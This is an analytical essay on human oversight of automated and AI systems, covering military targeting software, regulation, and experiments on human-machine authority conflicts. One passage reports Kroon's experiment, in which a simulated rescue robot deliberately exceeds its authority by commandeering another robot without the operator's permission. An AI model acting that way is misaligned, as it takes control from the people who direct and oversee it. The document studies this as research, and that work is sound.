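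The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and the companies behind it. The dairy operator whom most interviewees held responsible for obeying a false alert is a small example.

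A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a harder case. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman walking a bicycle across the road. The operator behind the wheel, whose job was to watch the road and brake if necessary, had been looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board gave this as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's weak safety planning and its failure to counter the inattention that comes with long, uneventful supervision. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. The operator had usable authority, because the brakes worked and an attentive driver would probably have had time to use them. But only the operator was held criminally responsible, even though Uber had designed the job.

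Organisations can benefit from having a person in this position even if the person changes nothing. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, which means making a product look better for the environment than it is. Some of the rights that EU data protection law gives people over automated decisions apply only if the decision is "based solely on automated processing", which may give organisations a legal reason to add a human reviewer, however little the reviewer does. Wilson and colleagues recommend asking what effect the person is supposed to have and what evidence there is for it.

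They argue that software for decisions such as hiring has no real loop, because the result does not routinely return to the source of the information. This objection to the word "loop" applies less to robots. A drone operator who watches the video, corrects the course and watches again is in a real loop, but can just as easily approve passes without reading them.

### Human decisions in the war in Ukraine

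Both armies in Ukraine use software to find or attack targets, and people's roles vary by system. The table draws on an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American security news site, and on Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

| System | What people decide | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Avengers (Ukraine) | Which targets are valid and which to attack | Finds possible targets in video from drones and cameras |
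| Last-mile guidance (both sides) | Which target to attack | Steers the drone for the final seconds, even if jamming cuts the radio link |
| Octopus (Ukraine) | The rules for engaging drones | Attacks incoming drones without approval for each one |
| Drone that hit Zaporizhzhia (Russia) | Where to send it and what kind of object it should look for | Chooses the target |

Avengers can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. Ukrainian officials say it filters information for people and does not replace their judgement. The Cipher Brief article warns that exhausted analysts may approve recommendations they have no real chance to re-evaluate.

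To find out whether the approvals are empty, one would have to know how many analysts there are, how long they spend on each target and how often they reject one. The volume alone, one asset every 50 seconds, day and night, is not enough to tell. If checking each asset takes five minutes, the whole list needs 1,000 hours of work a week, or 25 analysts working 40 hours each. An army could provide that many, and it does not need to check targets it does not plan to attack.

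Octopus does not ask a person to approve each interception, so nobody is left with a veto that they cannot use. The Cipher Brief article argues that waiting for each approval during a mass drone attack could lead to more deaths than letting the interceptor act under rules set beforehand. People keep their authority over those rules but give up real authority over individual shots.

Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. In its tests that month, drones had to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. The ministry says a human decides whether to use the technology. The operator usually also picks the target before the software takes over. If jamming then cuts the link, the operator has strongly influenced the attack but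 can no longer call it off.

In the Zaporizhzhia case, Russian operators launched about six drones on 6 July 2026 towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. The drones had no radio link to an operator. One of them apparently aimed at the station's propane tanks, missed, hit a block of flats and fatally injured three people. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said that machines were now "making decisions to strike".

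This account comes from a New York Times investigation, which relied on Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators. Their evidence was better than either army's statements because the drone's computer was not encrypted, so specialists could read the code that specified what it should attack. The Russian operators chose the area and the type of target, so they still made the decisions that put people in danger, but they gave up the chance to see the flats and stop the attack.

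### AI-supported targeting in Iran

There are conflicting accounts of American targeting in the 2026 war with Iran. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven, a system made by the American company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by late November.

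Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

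Both accounts can be partly right, because the Pentagon's statement is about who had authority, while the criticism is about whether people exercised it and on what information. An officer could have approved the strike on the school after reading an outdated database entry, for example. The campaign's speed of a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show whether people exercised their authority, because several teams can work at once and planners may have chosen some of the targets long before. An inquiry would need to establish who approved the strike, what they saw, how long they had and whether the warnings reached them.

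The official description of the operator's role may also be changing. In April the US military revised its doctrine on choosing targets. A new chapter on the future, quoted by NDTV, contrasts present systems, in which "a human initiates actions", with later ones, in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This change would be a move from something like an approval design towards something like a veto design. The doctrine also acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. In dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare*, Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that AI is taking on more military tasks at the expense of human judgement, and that this shift is speeding up operations.

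### When a party has more influence than authority

Zheng and colleagues point out that whoever controls which evidence and alternatives reach a decision-maker can influence the decision without having the authority to give final approval. The search drones' software does this when it proposes 200 cells and leaves out the other 800.

Control of shared resources has a similar effect. *Examining the Impact of Varying Levels of AI Teammate Influence* varied how much influence an AI teammate had over resources shared with people. People's own performance could stop improving when the AI's influence grew over time, while a decrease could encourage them to improve. People also felt a greater mental workload when the AI had a lot of influence.

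Practice is one possible reason for the difference in performance, since a person has more to do as the AI takes less. The higher workload is more surprising, because Rebensky and colleagues' participants reported a lower workload when software did more of the labelling. But software that fills in a label removes a task, whereas a teammate that uses up shared resources may force people to keep changing their plans.

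These effects did not consistently determine whether people accepted the AI as a teammate. People accepted it if it used its influence to help them with their personal goals. An operator's approval of an AI teammate is therefore weak evidence that it has stayed within its authority. The operator may not object to software that exceeds its authority in ways that help them, even if this harms the rest of the team.

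Suppose the four search drones share one charging station, and the planning software decides which of them charges first. The operator has the right to send any drone to the quarry, but the software has charged only the drone it plans to send to the northern ridge. The software has no authority over the quarry, but it has still prevented the flight. The rescue service could limit the software's influence by requiring it to keep one charged drone in reserve. Or it could formally authorize the software to allocate the drones, and stop holding the operator responsible for which ones are available.

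### The case for deferring to the machine

Low influence is not necessarily a fault. If the machine is usually right and the operator's own evidence is seldom strong enough to outweigh its advice, the choice most likely to turn out well will nearly always be the one the machine proposed. An operator who always makes the best choice will then have almost no influence, as Douer and Meyer found for the ideal operator of a very accurate weapon.

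The argument is easiest to see in cases where the two disagree. Let m be the probability that the machine is right about a pass and h the probability that the operator is. If each pass is either worthwhile or not, and their mistakes are unrelated:

P(machine right, given disagreement) = m(1 − h) ÷ [m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)]

If the software is right 95% of the time and the operator 80%, they disagree on 23% of passes, and the software is right in 83% of those disagreements. An operator who always insisted on their own view would lower the team's accuracy from 95% to 80%. Careful thinking by the operator would not prevent this drop, because the 80% figure already includes it.

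A review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Wilson and colleagues cite, gives this argument some support. In the more than 100 studies it covers, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to fall short when the AI was better than the person, and to outperform both when it was not. Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to poorer outcomes does not follow, because these losses are measured against the better of the two. If a person is right 70% of the time, an AI 90% and the two together 85%, the combination is five points worse than the AI but 15 points better than the person. Replacing a weaker AI with this one could increase the measured loss and still improve the decisions.

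The main limit to the argument for deference is that accuracy varies from case to case. Suppose the same software, despite its 95% average, is right on only 60% of passes near power lines, while the operator is still right on about 80%. When they disagree there, the software is right only 27% of the time, so the operator should overrule it.

The decision to cancel also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If a collision does 20 times as much harm as a needless cancellation, the operator should cancel whenever the chance of a collision is above about 5%. An operator who thinks the software is probably right can therefore still have good reason to cancel, unless the software has already weighed the harms in the same way.

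Someone also has to notice when the machine's accuracy changes, but an operator who has deferred to it for a year may have lost the skill to do so, which is one of Bainbridge's ironies. Accuracy is only relevant once people have decided what they want. A machine may be better at finding clothing in the grass, but that does not give it the right to decide how much risk to a herd of cattle is acceptable.

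### Sound deference and empty approval

An operator who defers for good reasons and one who has stopped paying attention can both approve 95% of proposals, cancelling 10 of every 200. Suppose a software update then makes 40 of the next 200 proposals faulty. The first operator now cancels 42, including 34 of the faulty ones. The second again cancels 10, including two faulty ones, which is the average result of choosing 10 at random (10 × 40 ÷ 200). Only the first operator's trust depended on how well the software was working.

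Evaluators need not wait for a bad update, because planted errors can create the same conditions. They can also look for other differences:

- An operator with good grounds for deferring can point to the machine's record in the kind of case at hand, and knows how their own compares.
- They can say in advance when they would stop deferring, for example near power lines or after a change of software.
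- They could have acted otherwise. Zheng and colleagues count an approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for further checks, and truly override the recommendation or refer it to someone else.

It would be unfair to test the dairy operator with planted errors, because the operator is right to obey every alert and cannot detect a false one without climbing a ladder. In a case like this, the judgement lies in the rule of always obeying, so the test should be whether somebody based that rule on the sensors' record and would revise it if false alerts became more common. Whoever sets the rule should also answer for the occasional ruined container.

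### What meaningful human control requires

The idea of meaningful human control began in the political debate about autonomous weapons and has spread to cars and surgical robots (Calvert, 2025, *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*). Its best-known philosophical version, by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, has two conditions.

- Tracking: the system's behaviour has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people concerned. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to temperature and ignores humidity.
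- Tracing: at least one person who designs or uses the system has to understand, both technically and morally, what it can do and what effects it may have.

Neither condition requires anyone to approve each action. If the search drones keep away from cattle because the rescue team cares about the animals, and the search leader understands how well they do this, both conditions could be met even if the operator never cancels a pass. Meaningful human control in this sense is broader than the direct supervision that advocates of meaningful human command reject. The right to cancel every pass would not by itself satisfy either condition if the operator didn't understand the software.

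Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turn the conditions into four properties that engineers can work towards:

1. The system has explicit moral as well as technical limits on where and how it operates.
2. People and machines have compatible pictures of the task, of each other's abilities and of who is in control.
3. People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
4. A record links the machine's actions to decisions by people who knew that they were responsible.

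The third property directly rules out a right that exists only in name. The fourth would help an inquiry like the one into the Minab strike. However, the properties do not specify how much ability is enough, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that the moral limits will stay unclear because people disagree about them. Calvert reports that several researchers complain that it is still unclear how to put the idea into practice.

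Calvert describes agreement on some basic requirements for weapons. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, the user should have accurate information about it and its surroundings, and people should be able to act and intervene in time. These requirements come closer to the three-part test of usable authority, and they also cover the user's information, which the test leaves out.

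### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that the people who command and operate them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. The directive does not require a person to control the weapon by hand or to approve each attack.

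It requires not only a right to intervene but also trained operators and an interface they can readily understand. According to a summary by the U.S. Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), the weapon must also have performed well under realistic conditions, and the people who authorise or operate it must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. If a weapon cannot keep to the limits of time and place that its commander intended, it must break off the attack or ask the operator for further input, though a drone without a radio link could only break off.

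None of these rules tests whether operators consider each case or catch the weapon's mistakes. A draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 is more specific about what operators need to exercise control. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require ways to intervene or end an attack, a fail-safe that allows manual control, adequate monitoring data, and records of how the system selected targets. It would also set up a database of failures and near misses, which could help show where operators intervene too late.

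The directive is under review. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, and that period ended in early September without public news of a new version.

Projects may also not follow the Pentagon's existing AI guidance closely. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

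### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act gives the most detailed account of what an overseer must be able to do. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, but the Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. In proportion to the circumstances, the overseer must be able to:

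- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- stop the system safely

For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A company that gave a reviewer an "override" button but no time to read the cases would struggle to show that it had met these requirements.

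Article 14 is the only one of the three standards that mentions automation bias, but being aware of a bias does not remove it. The article also doesn't set a minimum for how many of the machine's errors an overseer should catch. Two companies could give their overseers the same training and controls, and the overseers at only one of them might notice faulty output.

These duties are not yet in force. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, which include hiring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the amendments keep the requirement for competent overseers.

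Systems already on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although separate provisions cover systems meant for public authorities. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, gives the example of hiring software. If a company starts selling it before 2 December 2027 and never substantially alters it, the software may stay outside the Act indefinitely.

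## Who directs when the operator and the machine disagree?

Suppose a search drone's battery runs low while the operator is flying it by hand towards an orange patch in the grass. The software turns the drone for home, and the operator steers it back towards the patch. If the operator can take control at any moment, and the software resumes control whenever the operator lets go of the joystick, the drone may fly back and forth until it has too little charge to get home.

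Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, call this an authority conflict. They treat authority as a relation between two parties that may both need the same resource, such as a robot's steering, and they give it three strengths:

- access, which lets a party use the steering when the other is not using it
- pre-emption, which lets a party take the steering from the other
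- guaranteed control, which means the other cannot take it back

Any control one party gains, the other loses. If the software gets guaranteed control for the flight home, the operator's joystick has no effect. If both have only access, each waits for the other to finish. If both can pre-empt, as in the drone example, they can keep taking the steering from each other indefinitely. The scheme describes what each party can do, whether or not the rules permit it, so it resembles Wu and colleagues' causal definition of authority.

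Many disagreements can be resolved without changing who is in control. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that uncertainty about a fact calls for inquiry, competing plans call for deliberation, and conflicting interests may call for negotiation. If the operator and the software classify the orange patch differently, a closer picture may settle it. But this takes time and requires the operator to know that there is a disagreement.

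### The robot that drove away

*Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* (Dehais, Causse and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment that created an authority conflict with a real robot. The 13 participants worked at a French aeronautics institute and had all operated robots before. From a closed room, each supervised a ground vehicle outdoors using a video feed and a control screen.

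The robot drove itself to a search area and found a target with a short message on each side. The participant then took over with a joystick to read the messages, which meant bringing the camera within 1.5 metres. While the participant was doing this, the experimenter triggered a low-battery alert and the robot set off for base. Any movement of the joystick overrode the robot, but it headed for base again as soon as the participant let go.

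The correct response was to let it leave. Participants had learned this rule beforehand and practised it once. Three things on the screen also changed: the battery icon turned orange with a message below it, the control mode flashed twice, and the mission stage became "Back to base".

Nine of the 13 operators kept trying to read the target. They said afterwards that the robot's behaviour had surprised them and that they had noticed none of the changes on the screen in the 50 seconds available. The eye tracker and heart monitor recorded large differences between these nine and the other four.

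| After the battery alert | Nine who persisted | Four who let the robot leave |
|---|---|---|
| People who looked at the battery icon | 0 | 4 |
| Share of viewing time spent on the video | 95% | 82% |
| Average number of screen areas viewed | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| Rise in heart rate above resting level | 17 beats a minute | 3 beats a minute |

Psychologists call this narrow focus attentional tunnelling. Dehais and colleagues conclude that the conflict caused it, but it may have begun earlier. The nine had been spending more and more of their time on the video since the start of the mission, well before the battery alert. The four who let the robot leave had been looking around the screen more, and had lower heart rates, in the earlier stages too. Concentration on a difficult job may therefore have prevented people from noticing the alert. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because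 it had no group that saw the same alert without the robot driving away.

Under either explanation, the nine operators repeatedly took control from the robot without knowing why it was leaving. Under the procedure, the software had authority to steer at that point, but the operators could still stop it with the joystick. In a log of joystick movements, these operators would have looked unusually active.

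### Hiding the picture

Another alarm might not have helped people who had already missed three signals. In *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011) tried removing the video the operator was watching. When the battery alert began, the video disappeared for one second, and then an explanation of the robot's behaviour took its place for three seconds. The video then returned with the explanation on top of it for three more seconds. The robot stood still during this time.

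The researchers randomly assigned 23 people to work with or without this remedy. Eight of the 12 who worked without it persisted with the target. All 11 who had it understood what was happening, and ten let the robot return. The eleventh carried on deliberately, believing that the battery would last. (Tessier and Dehais instead report that nine let the robot return and two carried on.) Nine of the 11 looked away from the video area within a second of the picture vanishing.

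The 12 people without the remedy were probably among the 13 in the other paper, because the two groups' averages differ by almost exactly what one extra person would add. The two papers therefore should not count as separate demonstrations of the problem.

The random assignment makes this good evidence that the whole remedy works, at least for one kind of failure. But the remedy hid the video, explained the conflict and stopped the robot, and the experiment doesn't establish which of these mattered. An explanation shown in the middle of a working video might have done as well. Hiding the video can also be dangerous if the vehicle is near an obstacle. Dehais, Causse and Tremblay recommend it only as a last resort, when ordinary alarms have failed and safety is at risk.

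Software would then have to recognise when an operator has stopped taking in other information. Tessier and Dehais combined heart rate and gaze measures into a tunnelling score, and they report how it changed over time for two participants. Only one of them noticed the conflict, but both scores were already high before the battery alert. A system that hid the video whenever the score was high would have interrupted both. In *Towards Mixed-Initiative Human–Robot Interaction*, Chanel, Roy and colleagues (2020) continue this work, aiming to assign tasks and authority according to what the person and the machine can do at the time.

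### An offer of more authority

The robot with the low battery followed a rule that its operators had learned. In *Put Words into Action*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Kroon (2025) studied a robot that exceeded its authority.

In Kroon's experiment, thirty people each led a simulated rescue team of two robots. RescueBot searched by itself, while HelperBot followed the participant's instructions, and the participant decided when RescueBot could borrow HelperBot. About four minutes into the mission, RescueBot ordered HelperBot, without asking the participant, to help with an obstacle or a victim. The participant could not prevent this. Kroon chose an action that still served the rescue so that participants would object to the loss of control rather than the result.

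RescueBot then promised to do better. Half of the participants also got more authority: RescueBot now recommended actions instead of announcing them, and a new button let participants forbid it to call on HelperBot. Kroon measured trust three times.

| Average trust score | Before the violation | Just after it | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise only | 66.3 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| Promise and more authority | 63.8 | 61.7 | 55.1 |

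Trust kept falling in both groups. It fell further among those who received more authority, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.15). With 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Kroon suggests the button may have kept reminding people of what RescueBot had done.

Other problems could also have lowered trust. The simulation became roughly ten times slower during the mission, participants found the chat messages hard to follow, and robots waited when their questions went unanswered. Every participant experienced the violation, so there is no way to tell how far trust would have fallen without it. One participant praised the robots for acting entirely on the participant's decisions, and so may never have noticed that RescueBot had gone beyond them.

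Nine of the 15 people with the button used it to forbid the robots' cooperation, and the number of presses suggests that five of them had lifted the ban by the end. The button therefore gave participants a usable power they had lacked when RescueBot took HelperBot. This doesn't show whether the button made them trust the robot, but a rescue service might reasonably want one even if it didn't, because its purpose is to prevent the next violation.

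### By order, by agreement or on the machine's initiative

Kroon's button is an example of a change that the operator orders. Inagaki (2018), in *権限共有と権限委譲* ("Sharing and trading authority"), gives a more familiar example. A driver using adaptive cruise control sees a car in the next lane about to move in front. The driver switches the system off, makes room, and switches it on again. Control of the car's speed passes to the driver and back, both times by the driver's choice. Tessier and Dehais note that operators can use this power to prevent trouble, but may act too late or make matters worse, as some operators in Robinson and colleagues' cave searches did.

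If the machine switches control between itself and the operator, it can react faster than a person, and designers can define exactly what it will do in situations they have foreseen. But if only the machine can make the switch, an operator who sees it doing something wrong cannot take over unless the software is programmed to request help at that point.

Control can also pass by agreement, with either side proposing a change. This appears to combine the advantages of the other two methods, but it does not settle what happens when one side refuses. Tessier and Dehais describe earlier software that detected inconsistencies between the person's decision and the machine's, but its designers had not specified whose decision should then prevail.

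One solution is to decide before the mission who has authority. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for crews who supervise fleets of uncrewed naval boats. The crew chooses which kinds of action need human approval and which the boats can take by themselves, with the crew able to override them afterwards. For the most critical tasks, the crew can lock the setting so that nobody can switch it to autonomous during the mission.

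Descriptions of the "human-approved" setting differ. In one, the boat waits for approval. In another, it also proceeds if a visible countdown expires, which makes the setting a veto. A crew that locked a dangerous manoeuvre into this setting, expecting the boat not to act without a response, could be badly mistaken. Van Tuijn and colleagues list confusion over who is in control as a disadvantage. Their proposal is still a concept, and four naval experts assessed the interfaces that led to it.

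### When a machine should take over

The strongest case for letting a machine take control without permission comes from emergencies. *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) considers a car that can detect when a driver fails to do something necessary, such as braking for a stopped car, or does something dangerous, such as changing lanes into another vehicle.

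The car could sound a warning in both cases, which leaves the decision to the driver. But the driver may be distracted, may have too little time, or may misread the warning and dismiss it for a reason that seems sensible. If the warning fails, the car can intervene by braking or blocking the lane change, or it can do nothing while the accident happens. Inagaki argues that the car should sometimes intervene, and proposes three layers of help. The car first gives the driver a clearer view of the situation, then warns if the driver's behaviour does not suit the traffic, and finally acts if the danger continues or there is no time left.

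The objection comes from human-centred automation, a school of design which holds that people must be in command because they bear the ultimate responsibility for safety. A car that takes over may leave its driver answerable for a manoeuvre the driver did not choose, contrary to Flemisch and colleagues' rule that responsibility should not exceed authority. Taking over may also conflict with the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. The car may also be wrong, and an automatic stop for an obstacle that isn't there could cause a crash. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, reply that the principle of final human authority is correct in some contexts but not others.

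A possible compromise is to let the driver override the machine's correction. Inagaki calls this soft protection, as opposed to hard protection, which the driver cannot override. Drivers sometimes prefer soft protection, but it lets a mistaken driver cancel a correction that would have saved them. It may also give drivers little real authority in emergency braking. Inagaki thinks it unrealistic to expect them to judge the braking and intervene within a few seconds.

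Japanese regulators worried instead that drivers would stop paying attention if the car handled every emergency. At the time, automatic braking systems in Japan were designed only to reduce the damage from a collision. Inagaki thought this caution might deprive people, especially older drivers, of useful protection. Drivers have less reason to rely on emergency braking than on cruise control, which lets them rest for a long time, because they would be risking their lives to save a few seconds of effort.

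That argument is less convincing over a whole journey. A driver who believes the car will always brake may look at a phone for half an hour, gaining much more than a few seconds. Inagaki offers no measurements of how drivers behave, and accepts that people sometimes trust a device without having seen it work.

The robot with the low battery had soft protection, which operators could override, and nine of them did. Hard protection, which they could not override, would have sent the robot home every time, even if the battery sensor was wrong. Dehais and colleagues agree that automation should ideally override a person who endangers safety, but they think an override does little good while the person doesn't understand what the automation is doing.

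### A rule for switching

Inagaki's argument leaves open how much better one side must be before control should pass to it. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, an August 2026 paper by Sandeep Banik and Naira Hovakimyan, offers a rule for deciding this. At each moment, the rule compares the expected future penalty of leaving the machine in control with that of putting the operator in control. The penalty can include errors, energy and effort, and changing control adds its own.

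Suppose the machine is in control. Let M be the future cost if it stays in control, and H the future cost if the operator takes over. The operator's part in a change costs h, for example in attention, and the machine's part costs a. The operator's propensity to override, p, is the probability that an override happens when it is called for and the machine has not asked to hand over. The team has three sensible options:

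- the machine carries on: M
- the operator overrides: h + pH + (1 − p)M
- both agree to a handover: h + a + H

The middle formula contains both M and H because the override may not happen, in which case the machine stays in control. The best option is the one with the lowest expected loss.

In a one-step example, a drone is flying itself, and the operator would lose 2 minutes of search time by flying it from here (H = 2). A change takes the operator 0.3 minutes and the machine 0.2, and the operator's propensity to override is 0.7. If the machine would lose 2.6 minutes, the expected loss from an override is 0.3 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 2.6 = 2.48 minutes. The table compares this case with two others.

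| Machine's future cost (M) | Carry on | Override | Agreed handover | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 2.40 | 2.42 | 2.50 | Carry on |
| 2.6 | 2.60 | 2.48 | 2.50 | Override |
| 3.0 | 3.00 | 2.60 | 2.50 | Agreed handover |

In the first row, the operator would fly better than the machine, but not by enough to justify taking over. In the last row, so much is at stake that it is worth spending the machine's 0.2 minutes as well to make the change certain. An override is worthwhile once M − H exceeds h ÷ p, which is about 0.43 minutes here. The required advantage grows as the operator becomes less likely to follow through.

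When the operator is in control, a handover needs both sides to agree, so p doesn't affect the decision. The team compares H, the minutes lost if the operator keeps control, with M + h + a, the minutes lost if the machine takes over. Since h + a is 0.5 minutes, the operator should hand over only if the machine would do better by more than that. For example, if the operator would lose 2.6 minutes and the machine 2.2, handing over would lose 2.7 minutes in total, so the operator should keep control.

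With these figures, whoever has control keeps it unless the other would do better by roughly half a minute. This threshold discourages struggles for control like the one over the low battery, where the system counted no penalty when the operator took the joystick.

An agreed handover is the better way to make a change when the operator's propensity to override, p, is below h ÷ (h + a), which is 0.6 in the example. Below that threshold, the paper's printed conditions do not follow from its own costs. With a propensity of 0.3 and M at 2.4, they call for an agreed handover, which costs 2.5 minutes, when carrying on would cost 2.4.

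### What the rule assumes

Banik and Hovakimyan assume that the operator and the machine have the same goal and that everyone's costs are known. The rule can therefore determine who should fly the drone to the orange patch, but it doesn't help if the operator wants to save a person and the software is set to conserve the battery. To get simple formulas, they also assume that the vehicle responds in proportion to its controls and that costs grow with the square of the error.

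The propensity to override combines several different things in a single number. An override may fail to happen because the operator is distracted, trusts the machine, or gives a command that doesn't work. The first two causes concern whether the operator exercises authority, and the third whether that authority is usable. Yet in the model, the same operator responds to every handover request. The nine people who missed a flashing screen would probably have missed such a request too.

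Banik and Hovakimyan suggest estimating the number from experience, by dividing the number of times the operator overrode the machine by the number of times the machine was in control and had not asked to hand over. If the result is low, they advise alerting the operator or making it easier to take over. But like the intervention rate, this number does not measure how carefully the operator checked, and it may be low only because the machine is rarely wrong.

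The test simulated a drone that moved only up and down and had to descend to a set height. There were no human participants. One control program stood in for the human and corrected errors quickly but with high effort. Another stood in for the machine and corrected them slowly with little effort. The propensity to override followed a fixed schedule of 0.3, then 0.7, then 0.4.

Over 1,000 runs, the switching rule had an average cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the simulated human always had control and 45.6 when the machine did. These are reductions of 6% and 11%, although the paper's conclusion gives 35% and 47%. A simpler rule, which gave the human control whenever the error was large, had the highest average cost, at 55.3. It ignores the cost of each switch and whether the operator will act.

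The result is a useful check of the mathematics, but not yet evidence about operators. The runs lasted three seconds each and averaged 1.8 changes of control, which hardly gives a real person time to take control and hand it back. The propensity was also below 0.6, where the printed conditions are unreliable, for 17 of the 30 steps.

### Correct but unexpected

Comparing costs requires predicting, at least roughly, what the machine will do next, which is harder when software works out its own manoeuvres. A test pilot describes this difficulty in an article for War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy website. The pilot flew tests of collaborative combat aircraft, the uncrewed jets that the US Air Force is developing to accompany its fighters.

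Pilots learn to treat surprising behaviour as a fault. This makes sense for an autopilot, which follows fixed rules and should do only what its manual describes. The new software looks for solutions that its operator may not have considered, so its behaviour can be "both correct and unexpected". If pilots cancel everything that surprises them, the aircraft will do only what a pilot would have thought of. In the article's example, a patrol area loses one corner. A person would fly along the new boundary, while the software might cut across to cover more ground.

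On its first live flight in one of these aircraft, the software had to hold a height and speed and choose its own turns to stay inside an area on the map. The pilot judged one turn inappropriate and sent the aircraft onto a planned heading to reduce the risk that another unexpected turn would lead to a collision. That was sensible, since an override on a test flight does little harm and a collision could kill someone. But the incident is an odd example to use in an argument for accepting surprises, and the article gives no figures for how often surprising behaviour turned out to be right.

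A machine's action can surprise its operator without being wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of an aircraft's turns are faulty, and that its pilot is surprised by 80% of the faulty turns and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 turns, 40 faulty ones and 95 sound ones will surprise the pilot, so a surprising turn is faulty about 30% of the time. That is six times the overall rate, which makes surprise a good reason to look closer, even though most surprising turns are sound. A 30% chance of a fault is ample reason to override if another aircraft is near, but the pilot can wait and see if the worst result is a slightly longer patrol.

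The pilot wants the Air Force to write a manual for supervising such software in any type of aircraft. The manual would rate tasks by how hard they are for the software, since an oddly shaped patrol area may be harder for it than a new kind of mission. It would also express risks as probabilities and account for how much attention the operator can spare. Operators would compare the conditions they expect that day with those the software was trained on. Much of the decision about when to intervene would then come before take-off, when operators have time to think.

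The low-battery experiment is better evidence for the pilot's point than the test flight. The robot was right to leave, but this surprised the operators, and most of them fought it. A few seconds of explanation changed what people did, but the researchers could write that explanation in advance because a fixed rule sent the robot home. When software finds a manoeuvre that nobody planned, there may be no prepared explanation, and the operator has to judge the manoeuvre by its likely outcome.
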